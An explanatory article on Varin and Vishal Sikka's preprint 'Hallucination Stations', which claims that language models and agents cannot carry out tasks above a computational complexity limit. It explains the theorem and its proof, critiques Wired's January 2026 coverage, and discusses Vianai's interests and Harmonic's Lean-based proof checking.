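# How the Sikkas' 2025 preprint on the limits of AI agents became a news story in January 2026

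## The authors, the preprint and its first six months

*Hallucination Stations* is a six-page paper by Varin Sikka and his father, Vishal Sikka, on the limits of large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They posted it online in July 2025. They argue that a language model, or an AI agent built on one, must fail at tasks above a certain computational complexity, meaning tasks whose number of steps grows too fast as the input gets longer. The paper drew little notice until 23 January 2026, when the technology magazine Wired ran an article about it. Futurism, Gizmodo and outlets in several countries then covered it, and many said the Sikkas had proved mathematically that there is a fixed upper limit on what AI agents can do.

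### Terms

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Sikka and Sikka's example, "walked" splits into "walk" and "ed". The model produces its output one token at a time. It processes the user's request in one round of computation, called a forward pass, and outputs a token. It then runs another pass on the request plus that token to produce the next one. An answer of 500 tokens therefore needs about 500 forward passes, and the difference between the computation in one pass and in a whole answer matters a good deal in judging the Sikkas' proof.

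An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out multi-step tasks, often with tools such as a browser or a program interpreter. An agent is supposed to book a traveller's hotel room, for example, and not just list the hotels with vacancies as a chatbot can. The Sikkas' examples include shopping, financial transactions, filing taxes and managing industrial equipment. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The Sikkas mention two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, and doubt that the extra steps remove the limit, though they leave a rigorous analysis to "subsequent work".

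The Sikkas use the word "hallucination" more broadly than most people do. In ordinary usage, a model hallucinates when it makes a false or invented statement, such as citing a court case that never took place. The Sikkas also include any wrong result of a computation, and any right answer that a model reached by accident without carrying out the task correctly. By their definition, a model hallucinates if it makes a mistake multiplying two large tables of numbers, or if it guesses the product correctly. A reader who has only the ordinary meaning in mind will think their theorem is about made-up facts.

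The paper is a preprint, meaning its authors made it public before, or without, review by other experts. They posted it on arXiv, the free online repository where most AI researchers share their work. Volunteer moderators there check that a submission looks like scholarship and is filed under the right subject, and newcomers may need an endorsement from an established author, but nobody checks the proofs. A paper's presence on arXiv is a record of who submitted which text on which day, not evidence for or against its correctness. Many sound and important AI papers first appeared there as preprints.

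### Vishal and Varin Sikka

Vishal Sikka has spent most of his career running software companies, but he began in AI research. He wrote his Stanford doctoral thesis, *Integrating Specialized Procedures into Proof Systems*, in 1996, as he recalls in the World Economic Forum's *Vishal Sikka*. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", headed his qualifying committee, according to *Vishal Sikka*, a profile by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), where Sikka sits on the advisory council. (A qualifying committee normally examines a student before the thesis work gets going, so McCarthy did not necessarily supervise him.) The thesis was about fitting specialist techniques into a general-purpose reasoning system. Nearly thirty years later, he and his son mention similar remedies for the weaknesses of language models, which involve putting exact, specialised methods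 around a general model.

He worked at the German software company SAP from 2002 to 2014, the last four years on its executive board, and then led the Indian IT services company Infosys until 2017, according to Oracle's *Vishal Sikka*. He was SAP's chief technology officer before he joined the board, and Stanford HAI credits him with creating the company's HANA database. He was the first chief executive of Infosys who was not one of its founders. In 2019, according to GSK's *Dr Vishal Sikka*, he founded Vianai Systems, a Silicon Valley company that sells AI software and services to large enterprises. He has also sat on the boards of Oracle, GSK and BMW. His record in technology is serious, but little of it is in complexity theory, the branch of computer science to which the paper's theorem belongs.

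Much less is on record about Varin Sikka, the first-named author. The paper gives him a Stanford University affiliation and email address. In May 2026 his website, *Hi, my name is Varin Sikka*, still introduced him as a senior at Khan Lab School, a private school in California, and described a blog on linguistics, music and climate change. Its front page listed four posts: one on how language models translate, one on the hardest scripts and languages to learn, and two on planting trees to absorb carbon. The Sikkas cite the site for their code and a more detailed walk-through of a language model's computations, but the front page listed no such post.

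In a thread titled *Hallucination Stations*, which yonkeltron opened on the programmers' forum Lobsters, a commenter called hwayne wrote that Varin had published the paper between his last year of high school and his first year of college. That would be consistent with both the website and the Stanford address. hwayne also guessed that the father's part in the work was probably small. This seems doubtful, because Vishal Sikka submitted the paper to arXiv himself and the authors thank an employee of his company for "contribution and measurements".

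### Vianai's interest

Vianai had been selling products meant to prevent hallucination for more than two years before the paper appeared. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the company launched hila, a chat assistant for investors and analysts, in April 2023, with patent-pending technology that aimed to eliminate hallucination. A company press release, Reworked's *Vianai Introduces Powerful Open Source Toolkit to Verify Accuracy*, advertised trademarked "Zero Hallucination" capabilities in hila Enterprise, a platform for finance, contracts, legal and personnel work. Vishal Sikka said in the release that the company's "anti-hallucination techniques" had brought in customers. By April 2024 Vianai was also offering what it called "our agentic solution", which pulled tables and charts out of hundreds of thousands of documents.

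The paper also cites Vianai. Near the end, Sikka and Sikka call for "extreme care" in using language models where accuracy matters, then mention work that might ease the limits they describe, including building composite systems and augmenting or constraining the models with rigorous methods. They give three references for the rigorous methods. One is a paper on AlphaGeometry2, Google DeepMind's program for olympiad geometry. Another is a paper by Douglas Lenat and Gary Marcus on what language models might learn from Cyc, Lenat's long-running project to encode common knowledge as logical rules. The remaining reference is Vianai's home page, with the date 10 July 2025, the day the paper went online.

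Three of the eight people the Sikkas thank worked at Vianai. Two more, the philosopher and former Stanford provost John Etchemendy and the computer scientist Alan Kay, were on the company's board of advisers when it launched, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The paper lists Vishal Sikka's affiliation under its title but includes no separate statement of interests.

Vianai sells safeguards for language models, so it gains when customers believe that an unaided model cannot be trusted with exact work. It also sells an agentic product, so it doesn't gain if they believe agents are useless. Vianai therefore has an interest in the modest claim that a language model needs other software around it, but little interest in the claim that the press later drew from the paper, that agents face a hard limit. This is a reason to read the passage on remedies with some caution, but it doesn't count against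 the theorem, which anyone with the right training can check from the six pages alone.

### Three versions and no published review

Vishal Sikka submitted version 1 on 10 July 2025 and version 2 about eighteen hours later, on 11 July. Version 3 followed on 15 July. It was still the latest version on 22 January 2026, the day before Wired's article, so journalists found a text that the Sikkas had not revised for six months.

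The abstract shrank from six sentences and roughly 150 words in the first version to two sentences and 42 words in the third. In the longer abstract, Sikka and Sikka explained what hallucinations and agents are, said why it matters to know which tasks language models can perform, and promised examples and a discussion of consequences. Most of that material appears almost word for word in the introduction to version 3. The short abstract keeps the claim that "beyond a certain complexity", language models cannot carry out computational and agentic tasks or verify their accuracy. Neither abstract gives the level of complexity at which failure begins, so someone who read only the short one could not tell whether the claim covered a task such as booking a hotel room.

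The authors attached a comment to the first version: "6 pages; to be submitted to AAAI-26 after reviews". AAAI-26 was the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a major meeting in the field whose referees reject most submissions. Those referees see a paper only after it is submitted, so "after reviews" probably refers to comments from colleagues. On 22 January 2026 the comment was unchanged and no journal reference was listed. The conference was by then in session in Singapore, and *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026), another paper on hallucination, was on that day's programme.

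No evidence has surfaced that AAAI accepted the paper. Its proceedings came out on 14 March 2026, the date on Ainsley's *Hallucinations at the Firewall* (2026), a contribution on hallucination in cybersecurity. The Sikkas' paper has not turned up there, in a workshop programme or on a public review page. Paper Notes' *Hallucination Stations*, a machine-made summary, files it under "Conference: AAAI 2026", but the label may come only from the Sikkas' comment about their plans. At the time of the press coverage, Frank Landymore reported in Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* that the paper had not been peer reviewed. AAAI does not publish the papers it rejects, so the Sikkas may have submitted theirs and been turned down, or may never have submitted it.

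### From July 2025 to January 2026

Wired's article appeared 197 days after the preprint was first posted. Landymore described the paper as "months-old but until now overlooked", and the surviving online evidence supports that description of its public reception. No news report, forum thread or public post by either author has come to light from the second half of 2025, though search engines index posts on LinkedIn and similar networks poorly. The earliest forum discussion to turn up is the Lobsters thread, which followed the Wired article and by 29 January had four points and a single comment, a long and hostile one. The argument had also circulated privately. The Sikkas thank eight people, and they write in version 3 that they had "often heard" the question whether reasoning models escape the limit, so by mid-July they had already been discussing the idea with others.

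Meanwhile, the limits of AI agents had become a subject of public debate. At the start of 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, spoke of ChatGPT filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, foresaw a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. A year later the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport judged in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of these forecasts had come true. He described OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real-estate website. He acknowledged that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already handled multi-step programming jobs well, but said nothing comparable had arrived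 for other kinds of work. Explanations for the shortfall varied. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, told Newport that the underlying technology would never deliver what its makers had promised, while Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the industry had merely been impatient and should speak of a "Decade of the Agent". In October 2025 Founding Fuel's *Are LLMs Just Clever Parrots* had counted Karpathy, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, all prominent AI researchers, among those who saw fundamental limits in current language models. These were expert judgements that other experts disputed, whereas the Sikkas' preprint, already on arXiv, presented its claim as a theorem.

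## What the paper argues

The Sikkas' theorem compares the number of arithmetic steps a language model carries out on a prompt with the number the task in the prompt needs. If the task needs more, the model cannot have done it, whatever its answer looks like. Most of the six-page paper is spent on giving a formula for the number of steps the model carries out and finding tasks that need more.

### Counting steps

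The number of steps can grow at different rates as the input gets longer. Finding a name in an unsorted list of n names means reading all n in the worst case, so doubling the list doubles the work. Checking whether any two people on the list share a birthday by comparing every pair takes about n²/2 comparisons, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the work.

Big-O notation describes only this growth. A method that takes 3n² + 10n steps is O(n²), because for large n the n² term is much larger than the other one, and the factor of 3 does not change how the number of steps grows. Strictly speaking, O(n²) means "grows no faster than n²", apart from a constant factor, but people often use it for the actual rate of growth, as the Sikkas do when they write of a task "of complexity O(n³) or higher".

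| Input size n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 | about 1.1 trillion |

The complexity of a task is the number of steps the best possible method needs, which may be fewer than a particular method takes. For example, sorting the list by birthday and then looking for neighbours with the same date takes far fewer than n² steps for a long list. The Sikkas' argument depends on the complexity of the task, since they want to say that no procedure the model might have learned could be quick enough.

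### The cost of attention

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. However long the text is, d stays the same. It was 512 in the original model and is often several thousand in current ones.

The model then has to relate the tokens to one another. In "the bank raised its rates", the word "rates" shows that the bank is not the side of a river, so the vector for "bank" should reflect it. Transformers do this through self-attention. The model computes three new vectors from each token's vector, called the query, the key and the value. It compares one token's query with another's key to determine how relevant the second token is to the first. The value holds the content that the second token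 can pass on.

To score how relevant one token is to another, the model multiplies the first token's query by the second's key, number by number, and adds up the results, which takes about d multiplications. A text of N tokens has N² pairs, counting each token's pairing with itself, so scoring them all takes about N²·d multiplications. The model then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the values. The averaging takes about another N²·d multiplications, but big-O notation omits constant factors such as this doubling. It also omits the number of layers, the repeated rounds of this process within one forward pass, because that number is fixed for a given model. Vaswani and colleagues therefore list the complexity of self-attention as O(n²·d) per layer, where n is the length of the text.

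Computing the queries, keys and values also takes about N·d² steps, because each of the N vectors is multiplied by tables of roughly d by d numbers. Self-attention therefore takes O(N²·d + N·d²) steps in total. The first term is larger when N exceeds d, according to the derivation in *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026). With d at 4,000 and a text of 100,000 tokens, the first term is 40 trillion and the second is 1.6 trillion. The second term is larger for short texts, and Vaswani and colleagues noted that the sentences in translation systems were usually shorter than d.

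Sikka and Sikka acknowledge both terms but keep only N²·d because, they say, N "tends to be much larger". They point out that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 can take in a million tokens or more. They also say that the model's other operations grow only in proportion to N, or more slowly, so they use N²·d as the amount of computation for the whole model.

The Sikkas also cite *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022), mainly to support the N² in their formula. In it, Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde prove that, whatever method is used, the computation needed for self-attention must grow with the square of the text's length if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This widely used but unproved assumption is, roughly, that no method for solving a certain family of logic puzzles is much faster than trying every combination. They also show that a different, polynomial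 formula for the scores would allow computation in linear time, but they warn that fast approximations to ordinary attention may lose accuracy.

Sikka and Sikka changed their description of N²·d between versions. In the first version, they described it as the amount of computation needed for "producing one token". In the third, they call it the model's "overall computational complexity", although in their first example the model still does that much computation for each token it produces.

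### The same work for every prompt

An ordinary computer program can run until it finishes. A program looking for the factors of a large number may take a second or a week, depending on the number. A forward pass through a standard transformer performs a fixed series of multiplications and additions. The length of the text determines how many there are, and the content changes only the numbers that go into them.

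The Sikkas illustrate this with a measurement on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta with about three billion adjustable numbers. They gave it two prompts of 17 tokens each, one asking for a detailed explanation of renewable energy and the other for a number whose square equals four times its double minus twelve (the answers are 2 and 6). They report that on their set-up the model "always runs a total of 109243372873 floating point operations" for any input of 17 tokens. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. By their count, the model did about 109 billion of these operations for each prompt.

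The last step of the argument is what the Sikkas call their "intuition", that a language model cannot correctly carry out a task expressed in a prompt if the task's complexity is higher than O(N²·d). They reason that a task that needs some minimum number of steps cannot "obviously, be correctly completed in a smaller number of steps".

In this form, the argument does not depend on how good the model is. Better training data might improve a model's guesses, but it would not let the model perform more steps. A larger model, with a higher d, would do more arithmetic on each prompt. But d is fixed for any given model, while the size of the task can grow without limit, so a larger model would still fail once the task was large enough.

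### Strings and matrices

The first of the Sikkas' three examples is a request to list every string of k tokens that can be made from a set of n tokens. With two tokens, A and B, there are eight strings of length three: AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB, BAA, BAB, BBA and BBB. Each place in the string can hold any of the n tokens, so the total is n multiplied by itself k times, or nᵏ. With ten tokens, there are 10²⁰ strings of length 20, or a hundred billion billion.

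The prompt barely grows as the strings get longer. It has to name the n tokens, so N is always larger than n, but asking for strings of length 20 takes hardly more text than asking for strings of length 3. If the prompt has 100 tokens and d is 4,000, N²·d is 40 million. The model will still produce something, because it picks a likely next token at each step, and the result may look like the beginning of a correct list. The Sikkas say that this "is not the same as carrying out the task at hand". They conclude the same about variants of the request, including asking how many sentences of length k the tokens can form.

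Their second example is multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers. To get one entry of the product, the schoolbook method multiplies each number in a row of the first table by the matching number in a column of the second, then adds up the results. If the first table has m rows and n columns and the second has n rows and p columns, the product has m·p entries and each takes n multiplications. The total is m·n·p, or n³ if both tables have n rows and n columns, so two tables of a thousand rows and columns need a billion multiplications. The Sikkas say that a language model cannot correctly carry out this procedure when m, n and p all exceed the size of its vocabulary, the set of tokens it can read and write. Current models often have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, and exceeding that size in all three dimensions would mean more than 10¹⁵ multiplications.

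Cubic growth matters to the argument because the cube is the first whole power above the square in N²·d. In the case most favorable to the argument, the prompt is barely longer than n, so the task needs n³ steps and the formula allows about n²·d. The task then needs more steps than the formula allows once n is larger than d. With d at 4,000 and n at 10,000, the task needs a trillion steps and the formula allows 400 billion.

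The Sikkas add several tasks that, they say, need cubic time or more:

- finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, for which the standard Floyd–Warshall method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points
- listing all subsets of a set, of which there are more than a billion for a set of 30 items
- some ways of combining tables in a database
- simulating the flow of fluids
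- problems that involve the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any exponential, such as whether certain models of parallel processes can ever reach a given state

### Agents that check other agents

The third example is about agents. The Sikkas do not think agents need a separate argument, because anyone can turn a request to a language model into an assignment for an agent. An agent told to multiply two huge matrices has the same problem as a chatbot asked to do so. The Sikkas say agents' tasks "can clearly have computational complexity beyond" N²·d, but do not estimate how many steps it takes to book a trip or file a tax return.

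They then consider an obvious remedy, having a second agent check the first agent's work. They say this will not work in general, because checking a solution is often harder than producing one. Their main example is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits a set of cities and returns home. If one agent claims to have found the shortest route, a second agent can easily add up its length. But unless the second agent has a shortcut, it has to compare that route with all the others to confirm that none is shorter.

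For n cities, there are (n−1)!/2 possible routes. The salesperson's home is fixed, so there are n−1 choices for the first city to visit, n−2 for the next and so on. Multiplying these numbers gives (n−1)!, read "n minus one factorial". Dividing by 2 accounts for each round trip having the same length in both directions. Four cities give 3 routes, and ten give 181,440. Twenty give about 6 × 10¹⁶, which the Sikkas round to 10¹⁷. A computer that compared a billion routes a second would need almost two years to compare them all. The Sikkas say this count applies only if the checker works "without leveraging precomputed bounds, heuristics, or other approximations".

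The Sikkas say that exact solutions to many practical problems also often take exponential time, including planning delivery routes, packing goods into as few bins as possible and scheduling airline crews. They find software verification "especially pertinent" because writing and verifying software is one of the most common uses of language models. One way to verify a program or a chip is to examine every state it can be in, and the number of states multiplies with each added component. A design with 100 on-off switches has about 10³⁰ possible states.

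The general version involves two agents, A₁ and A₂. A₁ works on a problem that takes at least n³ steps, and A₂ has to check whether A₁'s solution is correct. A₂ is also a language model, so it can perform only N²·d steps. The Sikkas argue that any reliable check would in general need at least n³ steps, and conclude that A₂ cannot perform one.

### The theorem and its proof

After the examples, the Sikkas state in Theorem 1 that if a prompt of N tokens contains a computational task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is smaller than N, then a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". Here n is the size of the task, such as the number of cities or the number of rows in a matrix, and N counts all the tokens in the prompt, including the instructions. The Sikkas use "hallucinate" broadly, to include answers that are right by luck.

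The proof is two sentences long and relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. The theorem is about decision problems, which are questions with a yes-or-no answer, and idealised computers with a limit on their running time. According to the theorem, a large enough increase in the time limit always makes more problems solvable. For example, some problems can be solved in n² steps but not in about n.

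The theorem's proof uses a program, D, that takes the text of any program as its input, simulates that program running on its own text, and gives the opposite answer. If some program P that finishes within a limit, say n² steps, solved the same problem as D, the two would agree on every input. But when the input is the text of P, D gives the opposite of P's answer, so no such P can exist. D itself needs more than n² steps because simulating another program takes extra work. In the modern version of the theorem, that extra work is only a logarithmic factor, so D finishes well within n³ steps.

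The Sikkas apply this to language models by treating N²·d as the time limit. Under the time hierarchy theorem, a computer can solve some problems only if it has more time than this. A language model always stays within the limit. They conclude that any task that requires more time than O(N²·d) "will not be correctly carried out by LLMs". They say these tasks include their own examples and infinitely many others.

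In a corollary, the Sikkas extend the result to verification, arguing that people can give agents some tasks whose results no language model can correctly verify. They say that proving this only requires showing that many verification tasks take more than N²·d steps, and they refer back to their earlier examples, including the travelling salesperson problem.

The Sikkas also describe a prompt that they think would make the point without any of the examples. It tells the model to perform any task that takes X floating-point operations, where X is more than the model will perform in response. They measured 109,243,372,873 operations for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a 17-token prompt. If the model can perform no more than that, it would fail at a 17-token prompt that required one more. In the third version, they add that one can think of a model's "intelligence" as "bounded by this threshold", a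 remark that is not in the first version.

### The authors' qualifications

The discussion at the end of the paper is milder than Theorem 1. The Sikkas write there that a model faced with too complex a task "will in general respond incorrectly", rather than repeating the theorem's word "unavoidably".

They also limit the theorem's scope by allowing that composite systems, in which a language model is one of several parts, might do better. They don't discuss ordinary tools such as calculators and program interpreters, but an agent that passes a matrix multiplication to a conventional program would presumably count as a composite system. The program would do the n³ steps, and the model would only have to write the instruction.

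In the third version, Sikka and Sikka make a further concession that is not in the first. They say that their work is about "the limitations of individual LLMs" and that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". In support, they cite Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* and Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which they read as arguing that intelligence can emerge from parts that are not intelligent themselves. They do not say how much higher these abilities might be, or how the concession fits with their argument that a second agent cannot check the first.

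The Sikkas discuss reasoning models separately because these models seem to avoid the limit by generating thousands of intermediate tokens, each of which adds a forward pass and so more computation. They doubt that this can "bridge the underlying complexity gap", but they present the doubt as intuition and offer no theorem about reasoning models. They give two reasons. First, each token still comes from the same base operation with the same limited complexity, and a single step of the reasoning may already need more computation than that operation can perform. Second, the number of tokens a model can use for reasoning is far smaller than many complex tasks would require. A model that wrote down every route for 20 cities, even at one token per route, would need about 6 × 10¹⁶ tokens, while the largest models they mention can take in about a million. They also cite a 2025 study by researchers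 at Apple, who found that reasoning models failed on harder versions of a puzzle.

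## The Wired article of 23 January 2026

The preprint reached a wide readership through Steven Levy's *The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up* (2026). Levy, Wired's editor at large, has written about computing since the early 1980s. The article appeared in Backchannel, his newsletter for the magazine, and was a short opinion column based on a few interviews, not a review of the proof. Levy used the paper to ask whether AI agents would ever do what their makers had promised for 2025, and he concluded, despite the headline, that they would.

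### How Levy presented the paper

Levy began by recalling that AI companies had said 2025 would be the year of the agent, and that the promised change had then slipped to 2026 or later. He asked whether it might never come, and presented the Sikkas' paper as the case that it won't. He wrote that the paper "purports to mathematically show" that language models cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity, quoting the claim from its introduction. "Purports" leaves open whether the proof works, and Levy warned his readers that "the science is beyond me".

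Levy was less guarded in the rest of that sentence, where he credited the authors with puncturing the industry's vision "with the certainty of mathematics". He introduced Vishal Sikka as a former chief technology officer of SAP who had studied under John McCarthy, and his son Varin as a teenage prodigy. He did not explain the formula for a model's computation, the matrix example or the time hierarchy theorem. He reported that the Sikkas did not expect reasoning models to solve the problem, but left out that they had offered this as an intuition and put off the analysis.

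He also left out the Sikkas' unusually broad definition of hallucination. Later in the column he discussed hallucination in the everyday sense of invented facts, with examples from a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers. A reader would naturally assume that both papers were about the same problem.

### The exchange with Vishal Sikka

Vishal Sikka told Levy, "There is no way they can be reliable." Levy asked whether people should forget about agents running nuclear power plants, and Sikka replied, "Exactly." Levy added that an agent might still save time by filing some papers, if the user could put up with a few mistakes.

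Sikka's first remark is broader than his theorem, which concerns only tasks that need more computation than the model performs. It does not rule out an agent that handles smaller tasks reliably. The theorem also does not establish whether an agent could run a power plant, because Sikka and Sikka list managing industrial equipment among the uses of agents but never estimate how much computation it takes. A better reason to keep a language model away from a reactor is that it sometimes makes mistakes on easy tasks, which their proof does not cover.

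In the second half of the column, well after mentioning the power plant, Levy reported that Sikka had qualified his claim. Sikka told him that the paper was about a "pure LLM", a language model working alone, and that people can build components around such models that overcome the limitation. This is more optimistic than the paper, in which the Sikkas describe "mitigating" the limits as work in progress. It is also hard to reconcile with Theorem 1, which they apply to "an LLM-based agent" as well as to a language model. Most agents already have components around the model, so if the limit applies only to a pure LLM, it does not follow that agents in general are unreliable. Levy did not report asking Sikka how this fit with his earlier statement.

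Levy told readers that Sikka ran an AI services company called Vianai, but not that it sold safeguards against hallucination, the kind of component Sikka was recommending.

### Coding agents and Demis Hassabis at Davos

In favour of agents, Levy pointed first to programming, where they had become a clear success during 2025. People at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos that week were making the same point. According to the Forum's transcript of the session "The Day After AGI", Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that some of his engineers no longer wrote code and only edited what the model produced. He guessed that models might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's work.

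Levy's second piece of evidence was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at Davos that there had been breakthroughs in reducing hallucinations. Levy gave no figures and named no technique, so readers could not tell how large the improvement was. They also could not tell whether it affected the Sikkas' claim, because a model can invent fewer facts without being able to do more computation.

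Hassabis made more relevant remarks in two longer conversations at Davos. In the session with Amodei, he said that coding and mathematics were easier to automate than other fields partly because people can verify the output. A prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment, which takes longer. In the other conversation, which appears in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said he was sure that large models would be a key component of a system with all of a human's cognitive abilities, and that the open question was whether they would be the only one. He also expressed interest in hybrid systems such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which combined a neural network with a conventional search method. This is similar to Sikka's remark about building components around a model.

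On the day Levy's column appeared, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Hassabis considered current systems "nowhere near" human-level AI. In Hassabis's case, Levy therefore overstated the contrast between a sceptical paper and a confident industry.

### How Harmonic checks a model's work

On the industry's side, Levy gave the most space to Harmonic, a start-up that Tudor Achim founded with Vlad Tenev, the chief executive of the share-trading company Robinhood. Its system, Aristotle, writes its results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. Achim told Levy that it would be "a crazy world" if AI simply produced slop that humans couldn't check.

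To use Lean, someone first has to state a claim with complete precision. For example, the claim might be that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a number is even if it equals some number added to itself. If a is r + r and b is s + s, then a + b is (r + s) + (r + s), which is r + s added to itself, so it is even. Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions and the rules of arithmetic, and rejects the proof if any step does not, however convincing it looks to a human reader.

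Aristotle is built around a language model. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes how the system first writes a proof in ordinary language, then breaks it into lemmas, or small intermediate results. The system translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean and uses Lean's error messages to correct them. A search program then looks for a formal proof. The model suggests a next step, Lean carries it out and returns whatever remains to be proved, and the program follows up the most promising suggestions, much as a chess program explores moves. If a step splits a problem into several cases, the program has to prove them all. When an attempt fails, Aristotle keeps the lemmas it has proved, revises the list and tries again.

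The Harmonic Team write that the model's informal proofs typically have gaps and that some of the translated lemmas are wrong even after correction. These errors waste time, but Lean keeps them out of the final proof. Lean lets a user mark an unproved step with the word "sorry" and carry on, but Harmonic does not count a problem as solved until no such gaps remain. By that standard, Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. It produced no proof that passed for the sixth.

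This also explains Achim's remark to Levy that hallucinations are intrinsic to language models and necessary if AI is to go beyond human intelligence. Most of a model's guesses may be wrong, but occasionally one is an idea no human has had. A system can guess freely if something else reliably rejects the bad guesses.

Levy described Harmonic's latest result as a breakthrough in AI coding. The result was on VERINA, a set of test problems built by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Meta. Shanker (2025) announced it for Harmonic on 3 December 2025 in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, and said that Aristotle had taken the verification part of the test. Aristotle was given finished programs, each with a formal specification of what the program should do, and had to prove that the program met the specification or find a case in which it did not.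 It did not write the programs itself. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, it proved 160 of the 189 statements and disproved 23, leaving six unresolved. Harmonic compared this with the scores of language models that the benchmark's makers had tested when they created it, so the comparison does not show how far ahead of the newest models Aristotle was.

One of the programs finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of whole numbers. In the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 the answer is 3, because 3, 4, 5 appear in that order and no rising series in the list is longer. The specification defines the right answer by reference to every possible subsequence, and a list of 40 numbers has about 1.1 trillion of them. Aristotle proved that the program gives the right answer for every list of any length without going through the subsequences, just as the proof about even numbers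 covers all even numbers without trying any.

This matters for the Sikkas' argument about agents that check other agents. They singled out software verification as a case where the number of states to examine can grow exponentially, but a proof can sometimes avoid checking every state. The checker here is also an ordinary program that can run for as long as the proof requires, whereas the Sikkas assumed that the second agent was another language model with a fixed amount of computation. The Sikkas may not have disagreed with Harmonic about this, since one of the remedies they cite is AlphaGeometry2, and Aristotle's geometry solver builds on the first AlphaGeometry. Levy suggested that they might be on the same side.

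### Why the check does not cover a history essay

Levy noted that Harmonic's work was narrow and that history essays were beyond it "for now," because nobody can verify them mathematically. But a better model would not make them verifiable.

Suppose an essay says that the Treaty of Versailles led to the Second World War. To check this in Lean, someone would need a formal definition of "led to" and agreed premises from which the conclusion followed, and historians have neither. Lean can't establish even a plain fact such as the treaty's date. If a programmer entered 28 June 1919 as a premise, Lean could confirm that the treaty was signed before 1920. But it would also accept 1918 as the date, because it checks only whether a conclusion follows from the premises and has no access to the archives that would show whether the premises are true.

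A milder version of the problem arises with software. One of the 23 statements that Aristotle disproved concerned a program for finding the most frequent numbers in a list. The specification required tied numbers to come in order of first appearance, which the program did not guarantee. Aristotle's counterexample was the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, in which 4 and 1 both appear twice. Harmonic describe this in one place as a bug in the program and in another as a badly stated specification. Lean can establish that a program does not meet its specification, but a person has to decide which of the two is wrong.

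Achim has been careful to limit his claim. The Decoder quoted him as guaranteeing an absence of hallucinations within the areas Aristotle supports, "which are quantitative reasoning domains". Checking in such areas is very strict. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the Lean compiler, not a human or AI judge, decides whether each proof is correct on ProofBench, another test of Lean proofs.

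Achim also told Levy that most models were now intelligent enough to reason through booking a travel itinerary. He may be right, but Harmonic's results do not show it. A program can check that two flights connect and that the total is within budget, but it cannot check in the same way that the hotel has really kept the room, because that is a fact about the world.

### Tyagi's complaint and Levy's conclusion

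Levy then turned to businesses, where he thought errors were still serious enough to discourage wide use of agents. "The value has not been delivered," said Himanshu Tyagi, a co-founder of the open-source AI company Sentient. He argued that dealing with hallucinations can disrupt a whole workflow and cancel much of what the agent saves. Even an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Unless the failed jobs can be identified, someone has to check every job.

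This is a practical complaint about agents as of January 2026 and does not depend on the Sikkas' theorem. Better models or better checking could reduce the errors, but the theorem, if it held for agents, would set a limit that no improvement could remove.

Levy expected the errors to become manageable. He wrote that AI companies were building guardrails to filter out false output, that the gap between guardrails and hallucinations would narrow, and that the industry had too much at stake to let agents fail. He thought there might never be a single year of the agent, but that every year would bring more agents. Their work would always need some checking, and people would get careless about it and suffer disasters, some of them large. Eventually, though, he expected agents to be at least as reliable as people, as well as faster and cheaper.

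He based this forecast on the companies' incentives and the direction of the technology, and offered no measurements. The forecast is compatible with the Sikkas' examples. No person can compare 10¹⁷ delivery routes or multiply two enormous tables of numbers by hand, so an agent could also fail at those tasks and still be as reliable as a person at ordinary work.

### Who assessed the proof

Levy quoted one of the paper's authors, two founders of AI companies, Achim and Tyagi, and Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing. None of them is a complexity theorist, and neither Achim nor Tyagi commented on the theorem. Levy had said that he could not judge the mathematics himself, so he had more need of an outside specialist.

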